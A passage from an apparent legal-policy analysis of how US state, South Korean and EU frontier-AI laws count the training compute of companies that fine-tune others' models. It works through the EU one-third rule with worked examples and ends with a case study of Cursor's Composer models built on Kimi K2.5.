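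Whether a company must report depends on how much compute went into the model, but none of these documents has to include that figure. Even if A were a frontier developer and had published everything required of it, B might still be unable to work out its total.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, originally used a different test. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a "large developer" under that version as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The original act also covered some distilled models. B spent about $17 million on computing in the example, so it would not have been a large developer under this test, whatever its revenue.

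New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test and reduced the penalties. The text on the New York State Senate website uses California's rule for counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the two laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers. One qualifier exempts accredited universities doing academic research, which would include a university laboratory that fine-tunes a large open-weight model for such research. The argument about the compute a person has used should apply in New York as well as in California.

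Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes frontier developers from companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models. B does not fit easily into the second group because it changes a model's weights.

Illinois came closest to answering the question directly. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, the state's first frontier text, copied California's phrase about the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use". Eight days later, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a second amendment that dropped this phrase and added two sentences on modified models. One excluded the original developer from the definition of a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version", and the other included the person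 who made the modified version if that person met the definition for that version.

On May 21 she filed a fourth amendment that deleted both sentences. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate adopted all four amendments that day and passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

The amendment gives no reason for the deletion, but the first sentence had an obvious defect. Read literally, it could have freed a company from the law as soon as anyone outside the company published a modified version of its model, which happens to popular open-weight models within days. The second sentence did not settle how to count compute either, because it covered modifiers only if they already met the definition. Deleting both sentences avoided a large loophole but left the ordinary case of A and B without a rule. The deletion does not show that legislators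 wanted A to be responsible for B's version, since they may have thought the general definitions were enough.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the model definition. This wording is less favorable to B than California's because it no longer refers to what the person has used, which makes it easier to argue that B's total should include A's run. B can still reply that it trains its model using 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which does not meet the specifications. Latham & Watkins treat the definitions in all three states as materially the same, and the legislators probably intended that, but a court could give the omission some weight.

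*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, director of a coalition of small AI companies, told legislators that firms adapting large or open-source models would typically fall under the definition. He is right on the cumulative reading. His objection that startups could not afford the law's audits is less convincing, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need one. As in California, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

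Illinois requires more reporting than California. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every year and whenever the model's ownership changes. Publishing weights under a license would not normally transfer ownership, so a download by B should not require A to file again. From 2028, large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

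The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so each large developer sets its own test for a "substantially modified" version. This may work for a company updating its own model, but two companies could make the same modification to the same weights and disagree about whether to report it.

### South Korea's cumulative threshold

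South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies its threshold to AI systems, based on their cumulative training compute. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria on the technology and its risks. An "AI business operator" must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The term includes companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services.

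The case for covering B's system is stronger here than in California. "Cumulative" most naturally means all the training behind the system, and the Act has no phrase limiting the count to compute the operator itself has used. At 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, the system would meet the compute part of the test, though it might not meet the other criteria. The duty also has no revenue exemption like California's. B would again need to know A's compute figure.

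### Dates and duties

| Law | Compute counted | Who reports what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Original run and later training; probably only what the person itself used | Frontier developers publish a transparency report and report incidents within 15 days; large ones add a framework and summaries of internal risk | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same rule as California | Similar documents; incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
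| Illinois, SB 315 | Same list of activities; less clear whose compute counts | Similar documents; incidents within 72 hours; large developers add a disclosure statement and an annual audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Cumulative training compute of the system | AI business operators submit the results of their risk management to the ministry | January 22, 2026 |

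As of October 2026, the California and South Korean laws are in force, while New York's and Illinois's have been enacted but have not taken effect. California's definitions may change because the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and can recommend updates to the legislature, according to the National Law Review.

Federal law could also displace the state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that President Trump's national policy framework calls for overriding state laws that regulate AI development, and considers the California and New York laws likely targets. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft mentioned earlier, largely follows the states' definition of a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft adds a revenue minimum for all frontier developers, not only large ones, so a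 modifier with low enough revenue would have no duties under it even if A's compute counted.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, sorts developers into tiers partly by spending. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines the "large" tier as more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI. The bill text from the same office includes fine-tuning and modification in that spending. B could calculate its total from its own accounts. It spent about $17 million on computing, so it would fall far short of the large tier unless it spent heavily on other AI work.

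## The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act places its duties on the provider, which is the party that develops a model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

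In the smaller version of the running example, company A uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and is the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. Company B adds 2.4 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25. B has the heavier duties only if it is also a provider, and the Act does not explain when a company that modifies a model becomes one.

### The gap in the Act

Three of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles, address fine-tuning. Recital 97 states that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but not how much modification this takes. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, for example to adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. This limit implies that some modifiers are providers, but the recital does not specify which ones. Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation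 and fine-tuning in the cumulative compute, but does not address cases where different companies do them.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines follow the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. They reject a broader reading of recital 97, under which anyone who briefly fine-tuned a model and published the result would be a provider.

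The Commission approved this text in July 2025 as document C(2025) 5045. The final version reportedly followed in November as C(2025) 7719, and in April 2026 the Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third test. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission is the sole enforcer of these duties and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a modifier has good reason to follow them.

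### From fixed limits to a fraction

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, had first proposed a different test. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* suggested fixed limits. A modifier would have become the provider of a general-purpose model by using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 that the draft took as the sign of such a model. It would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model in either of two cases:

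- the original already had systemic risk, and the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- the original did not, but the compute of the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25, and the modifier knew the original's compute or should have known it.

B meets the second condition if it knows A's figure, so the draft would have given B the heaviest duties. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have examined the risks of such a model. The original developer had no duty to assess systemic risk, because its own model was below the threshold.

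The July text dropped this cumulative test without giving a reason. Under the test, a trivial addition to a model just below 10^25 could have brought the heaviest duties, a common problem with simple cumulative counts. The Commission could have avoided this by requiring a minimum addition as well as a total above 10^25. Instead it chose a test based only on the ratio of the added compute to the original model's compute.

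The European Commission defends the ratio with an argument about model size. By the standard formula, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and further training on d tokens takes 6 × N × d. The ratio is

(6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D,

so the size of the model cancels out, and the test asks whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. In the example, A used about 27 trillion tokens. B would become a provider at about 9 trillion and has used 8 trillion.

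A fixed limit treats large and small models differently. The draft's 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have allowed a modifier to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, but a model with 50 billion active parameters on only 10 billion. The Commission wanted to treat modifiers equally whatever the size of the model. It adds that a relative test does not discourage people from modifying small models, because although their limit is lower in FLOP, training them on the same amount of data also takes less compute.

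This argument supports using a ratio, but not a third in particular. The Commission bases that number on its expectation that a modification of this size will change the model's properties enough that regulators and other companies need to know about it, and will use enough data to raise copyright questions. For systemic-risk models, it also thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The guidelines cite no experiments on any of these points.

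Judging by some existing models, one third seems too high a threshold for identifying changed capabilities. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 20 percent of the pre-training compute. Another company doing the same work would have stayed well below the threshold, even though the ability to reason at length is an important change in what a model can do. Olmo 3 Think needed only 9 percent, measured in chip-hours. But the threshold also exempts nearly all of the many companies and hobbyists who fine-tune models for narrow purposes, as the Commission clearly intended. The Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present and calls the test mainly forward-looking. Cursor's Composer models, built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, may be an example of modifications that do reach it.

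It is unclear whether a modification below the one-third threshold can ever make someone a provider. The guidelines call the fraction an "indicative criterion" and say the Commission will assess each case individually. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that factors other than compute could also make a change significant. The FAQ, however, says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. Orrick's reading is probably right because the guidelines are the more carefully considered document, but a modifier at 20 percent could fairly complain if the Commission treated it as a provider without warning.

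### When the modifier does not know the original compute

A modifier cannot calculate a third of an unknown number. The guidelines therefore set a fallback for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it:

- if the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

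The second figure comes from the Commission's test for general-purpose models. The Commission raised the test's threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after the consultation, because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it did not consider representative. A model above the threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, but a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

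The fallback is nearly always stricter than a third of the original model's actual compute. An ordinary general-purpose model has normally used between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so a third of its compute is between one and a hundred times the fallback. For a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true limit is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the fallback is a fifth of that. The fallback is more lenient only for unusual models, such as one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that the Commission has individually classified as having systemic risk.

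A third of A's compute is 2.67 × 10^24, and B used less than that. If A has published too little for B to estimate A's compute, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^22, and B used 72 times that amount. B then becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, although its training has not changed.

The Act does little to help B get this number. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers computational resources. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers its tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but the FAQ does not list compute among its contents. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from both sets of documents. B therefore depends on A's goodwill for the number of training tokens, since a strict fallback gives A no reason to share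 it even if it gives B a reason to ask.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document only its modification, so it does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model, which it usually could not do. Its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must normally also appoint a representative there.

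These duties apply only if the modifier places a general-purpose model on the EU market. B can do this by offering downloads, selling access over the internet or building the model into an app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. If B's training left the model able to do only a narrow set of tasks, it might no longer be general-purpose, in which case B would have no duties as a model provider, however much compute it had used.

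If the original model has systemic risk, however, and a modifier uses more than a third of the original's compute, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has systemic risk, and the modifier takes on all the duties of a provider of such a model. The April draft said explicitly that these duties would cover the whole modified model, not just the modification, and that the modifier would have to assess its risks anew, using whatever information about the original was available. The final guidelines omit that sentence, but the conclusion still seems right, because nobody can sensibly test a modification separately from the model it belongs to.

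The modifier must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after it reaches the limit or learns that it will. Since a company normally plans its compute before a large run, the deadline can pass before training ends. In the notification, the company gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated the amount, including any approximations.

A company can argue in its notification that its model has no systemic risk despite the compute. It would have to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still has the risks the safeguards are meant to control. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only when it tells the company it agrees.

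### Fine-tuning through an API

Many companies fine-tune models without holding the weights. They choose training examples and send them to the original developer through an API. The developer runs the training on its own chips, keeps the modified weights and sells the customer access to them.

According to a footnote in the guidelines, whether the original provider or the other company has modified the model depends on the individual case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. In the usual arrangement, that factor points to the original provider. The training then counts as part of the provider's own model, and the one-third test does not apply because it covers only outsiders.

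Suppose B had sent its data to A, and A had run the same 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training on its own servers. If A counts as the modifier, its total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and A must notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model. If B instead downloads the weights and runs the same training itself, A's total stays at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Control over the weights may not settle every such case. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets that model under its own name. The guidelines give the example of one company building a model on another's behalf. B could fit that description if it planned the training, paid for it and sold the result as its own. The case for treating A as the modifier is stronger when A offers a standard fine-tuning service and can refuse, inspect or delete what customers make with it.

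The guidelines also don't specify how A should count training by many customers. If a thousand customers each add 10^22 FLOP to separate copies, the additions total 10^25 FLOP, but each copy contains only one of them. The general rule is to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. One customer's training doesn't contribute to another customer's copy, so the better reading is that A should calculate the total for each copy separately.

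### What goes into the count

An annex to the guidelines explains which compute to count. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it means cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

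| Activity | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Training behind weights that a developer inherits or merges into its model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
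| Failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Excluding research makes a large difference to the count, since it would probably leave out most of the experiments and failed runs that dominated Olmo 3's chip-hours. This helps both modifiers and original developers, who don't have to work out which old experiments led to which model.

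If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to select the 10. By the same reasoning, the cumulative count should include every attempt a model generates during reinforcement learning. The narrower measure probably excludes these attempts, because generating text does not itself update any weights.

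The result of the one-third test can depend on whether generation counts toward the modifier's compute. If all of B's training were reinforcement learning, about a quarter of its operations would be generation. A's model has no systemic risk, so the narrow measure, which excludes generation, would apply and B's share would fall from 30 percent to 22.5 percent. If the original model had systemic risk, generation would count. With the same proportion of generation, a modifier whose weight updates used 27 percent of the original's compute would then reach 36 percent and become a provider, assuming the original had used little synthetic data of its own.

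The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. This makes sense for text collected from the internet, but the exclusion has no exception for developers who generated the data themselves. Read literally, it would let B publish the text from its reinforcement learning and leave the compute used to generate it out of the cumulative count, which would bring the total below 10^25.

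Inherited weights are the most important item for a modifier. When a developer starts from existing weights or combines those of several models, the compute behind them counts toward the new model's total under the annex. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train would produce a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the merging itself takes almost no compute. The annex does not cover how to count when both models descend from the same base. Counting the base once is more sensible, since it was trained only once.

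Providers can calculate compute using either the standard formula or the time their chips ran, and must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The annex gives the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active. The April draft referred to active parameters, which is the right number for mixture-of-experts models.

In the provider's best judgment, an estimate only has to be accurate within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable because companies often have to produce the figure before training ends, but it is large compared with the margins in the example. If A reports 8 × 10^24, the true number could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. B's share would be between 23 and 43 percent, so B could be above or below the one-third limit even if it knew its own compute exactly.

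### A model above 10^25 with no responsible provider

These rules leave a gap in the case of A and B. Under the annex, A's compute counts toward B's model, and the cumulative total of 1.04 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But B used only 30 percent of A's compute, so under the guidelines it is not a provider and has no duties.

A has no duty to assess B's version either. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf. B is an independent company, so its training does not count as part of the life of A's model. If A had hired B to do the same work, A's total would have been 1.04 × 10^25 and A would have had to notify the Commission.

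This can happen whenever the original used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the original used C, a modifier can add up to C/3 without becoming a provider, which brings the total to at most 4C/3. That exceeds 10^25 only if C is greater than 7.5 × 10^24. If C itself exceeds 10^25, the original developer already has a systemic-risk model. Within this range, the amount that takes the total to 10^25 falls quickly as the original grows:

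| Original compute (FLOP) | Addition that brings the total to 10^25 | Largest addition without becoming a provider |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 (33%) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 (25%) | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 (11%) | 3 × 10^24 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 (1%) | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The rule works better below the range. If A had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and B had added 5 × 10^24, B would have exceeded a third of A's compute and become a provider. The model's cumulative total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so B would have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model.

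The gap also makes B's duties increase abruptly. B has none at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trains slightly longer and passes 2.67 × 10^24, it becomes a provider, and its model counts as a systemic-risk model because the total is already above 10^25. The extra computing would cost about $190,000 at the 2024 prices quoted earlier. Few companies would accept a set of safety duties for so little extra training, so a well-informed modifier would probably stop just below a third.

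The models missed in this way may not be the most dangerous. Their total training compute can be at most 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and by 2026 a model needs much more than 10^25 FLOP to be among the most advanced unless its developer is unusually efficient. The gap matters more in principle, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP so that somebody will examine each such model. If A had done all the training itself, somebody would have had to examine the resulting model.

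Orrick suggests that the original provider implicitly remains responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. A's documentation duties would then apply to B's version to some extent, but this reading fits poorly with the guidelines, which apply "different considerations" when another actor modifies a model. It would also give A duties it could not perform, since the Act does not require B to tell A anything. Orrick proposes that A require customers by contract to report their modifications. That may work for a commercial license, but A could lose the open-source exemption by adding too many conditions to a free license.

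Orrick also mentions an exception, drawn from the EU's guide to product rules, under which a company that markets the modified model under its own name might be the provider whatever its share of the compute. Since most modifiers name their own versions, this exception would leave the one-third rule with very little effect, and the Commission is unlikely to have intended that. It is safer to conclude that neither A nor B has to assess the systemic risk of B's model.

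If A clearly forbids distribution and use of its model in the EU, for example in its license, and B builds the model into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat B as the provider of the model itself. B would then seem to be responsible for the full 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, without any one-third test, and could go from having no duties to having the heaviest ones.

### Whether designation closes the gap

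The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The Commission could use designation to deal with a modified model that turned out to be dangerous, even if the modification used very little compute. But designation places duties on the provider, so the Commission would first have to treat B as a provider. It could argue that B had significantly changed the model's capabilities or risk, which is the underlying test, and that the one-third figure is only indicative. Moving from 8 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would not by itself prove a significant change, so the Commission would need evidence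 about what the model can do.

The Commission would also have to know about the model. The duty to notify is meant to make companies come forward before they finish training, but B has no such duty. The Commission might hear of B's model from the scientific panel, the press or B's competitors, probably after B had released it. A designated provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If B had already published the weights, other people could keep using and modifying them whatever B then did.

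Designation is therefore a useful backstop for a few conspicuous models, but it does not replace a notification rule. The dropped test from April 2025 would have identified B's model in advance if B knew A's compute, but a modifier could escape the cumulative count by not knowing that figure. The final rule has the opposite effect, because B has no duties if it knows A's compute but must document its modification and publish a data summary if it cannot find the figure.

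### Successive modifications

Developers often modify open-weight models that others have already modified. Suppose company A releases a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and four unrelated companies modify it in turn, each starting from the previous version and adding 30 percent of that version's total compute.

| Stage | Added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A's original | – | 4.0 × 10^24 |
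| First modifier | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Second modifier | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Third modifier | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Fourth modifier | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 |

Each step multiplies the total compute by 1.3, so after four steps the final model has about 2.86 times the compute of the original and exceeds 10^25 FLOP. No company has used more than a third of the compute behind the model it started from, so if that is the right comparison, none of them is a provider.

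The guidelines refer to "the original model" without explaining which version that is after several modifications. If the first modifier did not change A's model enough to become a provider, one can argue that its version is still legally A's model, and that A's compute is the baseline. The second modifier's 1.6 × 10^24 would then be 39 percent of the original compute, which would make the second modifier a provider. But this reading only slows the growth in total compute. Four companies could each add 30 percent of A's compute, or 1.2 × 10^24, and together bring the total to 2.2 times A's without any of them passing one third.

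The answer is clearer if one company makes all the modifications. Orrick says the guidelines do not address this case either, but advises companies to keep a running total, because the guidelines stress a model's whole life and the Act counts compute cumulatively. This is good advice, because B could otherwise avoid the limit by dividing one training run into four. In the table's example, a single company that made the first two additions would already have used 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 69 percent of A's compute.

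When separate companies modify a model in turn, adding their modifications together would close the loophole, but it could unfairly make a company that made a tiny change to the fourth version responsible for all the earlier changes by other companies. A rule that combined a cumulative total with a minimum addition by the company itself would avoid both problems. Hacker and Holweg have proposed an alternative test.

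### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, demand that a provider reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine, and that the powers cover companies based outside the EU.

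The maximum fine is never below €15 million, which matters for companies that modify models. A company with €80 million of turnover could be fined up to €15 million, more than six times 3 percent of its turnover (€2.4 million). The Commission can consider whether a company has followed the official code of practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can adopt to show compliance. Companies that do not sign the code should expect more questions, including about modifications to their models.

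Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A modifier that becomes the provider of a new version probably cannot use the extra time, even if the original model qualifies for it. The modified version is a new model with its own provider, and its deadline depends on when it reached the market.

The Commission was still working out its enforcement procedure in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. Because a fine could come years later, a modifier whose added compute is close to a third of the original model's training compute has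 good reason to keep records of its estimates, including the basis for its figure for the original developer's compute.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the main changes concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* also mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI published on July 18, 2026, but this is probably a slip for July 18, 2025, when the Commission published the original guidelines. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and practice change. It can also change the 10^25 threshold by a separate legal act, which would change the fallback limit for modifiers of systemic-risk models, because the guidelines define that limit as a third of the threshold.

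## Cursor's Composer models, trained on top of Kimi K2.5

On March 19, 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model it made by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a Cursor employee, about three quarters of the compute behind Composer 2 was Cursor's own. If that is right, Cursor is a downstream modifier whose added compute was about nine times the threshold in the EU's one-third test.

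### How the base model became known

Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in an outgoing request. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote on X that not mentioning the base model was "a miss". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, under an authorized commercial partnership.

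The discovery depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The Commission cannot apply the one-third test to a model if it doesn't know the model has a base, so without the identifier it would have had to rely on Cursor to come forward. A company that notifies the Commission must explain how it estimated its compute, which would in practice reveal the base, but only to the Commission.

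Kimi K2.5's license did more for public disclosure than any of these laws. It is a modified version of the permissive MIT license with an attribution clause, and VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have complied with that clause at first. Only Moonshot could have enforced it, and Moonshot was pleased with what Cursor had done. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026.

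### What Cursor added

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of training. The team first compared possible base models on their programming knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how well they tracked changing states. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

The first stage was continued pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens so the model could work with more code at once, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on selected programming tasks.

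The team tested whether this stage helped the reinforcement learning that followed. It used the same recipe on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. Composer 2 worked on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. It made several attempts at each task and received rewards for correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. Cursor updated all the model's weights rather than training only a small set of added weights.

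The technical report compares the result with the base on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing software problems in several programming languages | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

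The largest gain is on Cursor's own benchmark, which resembles the training, so part of that gain may reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears when measured against Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5. But the gain on Terminal-Bench, which Cursor did not design, is large by either measure.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Cursor checked this by giving the model several attempts at each problem and counting the best one. This score also rose during training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The underlying question in the EU test is whether the model's capabilities changed significantly, and the result supports the view that they did. None of these benchmarks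 measures whether the model became more dangerous.

### A quarter of the compute

Accounts of what Robinson said differ. VentureBeat reports that roughly a quarter of all the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports that a quarter of the pre-training came from the base. VentureBeat's version is probably accurate, because Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) also describes Robinson's figure as a split of compute, and Cursor later gave its figure for Composer 2.5 as a share of compute.

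The difference matters little for the EU's one-third test, because Cursor's added compute is at least nine times the limit either way. If a quarter of all the compute came from the base model, Cursor added three times the original amount. If the quarter refers only to pre-training, Cursor's continued pre-training alone used three times as much compute as Moonshot's pre-training, and its reinforcement learning used more.

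Sanger's post also mentions "a 4x scale-up", which VentureBeat takes to mean training compute. That would fit Robinson's figure if Sanger was comparing the total compute with the base model's. But Sanger may have meant that Cursor used four times as much reinforcement learning as for an earlier Composer model, so the 4x figure is weak support for Robinson's.

A chart caption in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says of Composer 2.5 that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". By that figure, Cursor added about 5.7 times the compute of the base (85/15), which is 17 times the EU limit. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the same chart as dividing the other 15 percent equally between Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.

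### From percentages to FLOP

Cursor has given these shares without a total in FLOP, but Moonshot has published enough to estimate the compute of the base. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text and then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images to make Kimi K2.5. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The standard formula gives

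6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The training runs for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 each account for half of this total, which agrees with the equal shares in Cursor's chart. Kimi K2.5 started from the weights of Kimi K2, so counting only the second run would give half the correct total.

The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also slightly overcounts the second run, because part of that run trained only a separate component for processing images. A reasonable range is 5 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper end allows for later training worth about 20 percent of the total, the share estimated for DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K2.5 is therefore probably below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

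Dividing this estimate by the base's share gives the total for each Composer model. The ranges below also allow for Robinson's "quarter" meaning 20 to 30 percent, and for the base's share of Composer 2.5 being 14 to 16 percent.

| Model | Cursor's addition (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5 to 7 × 10^24 |
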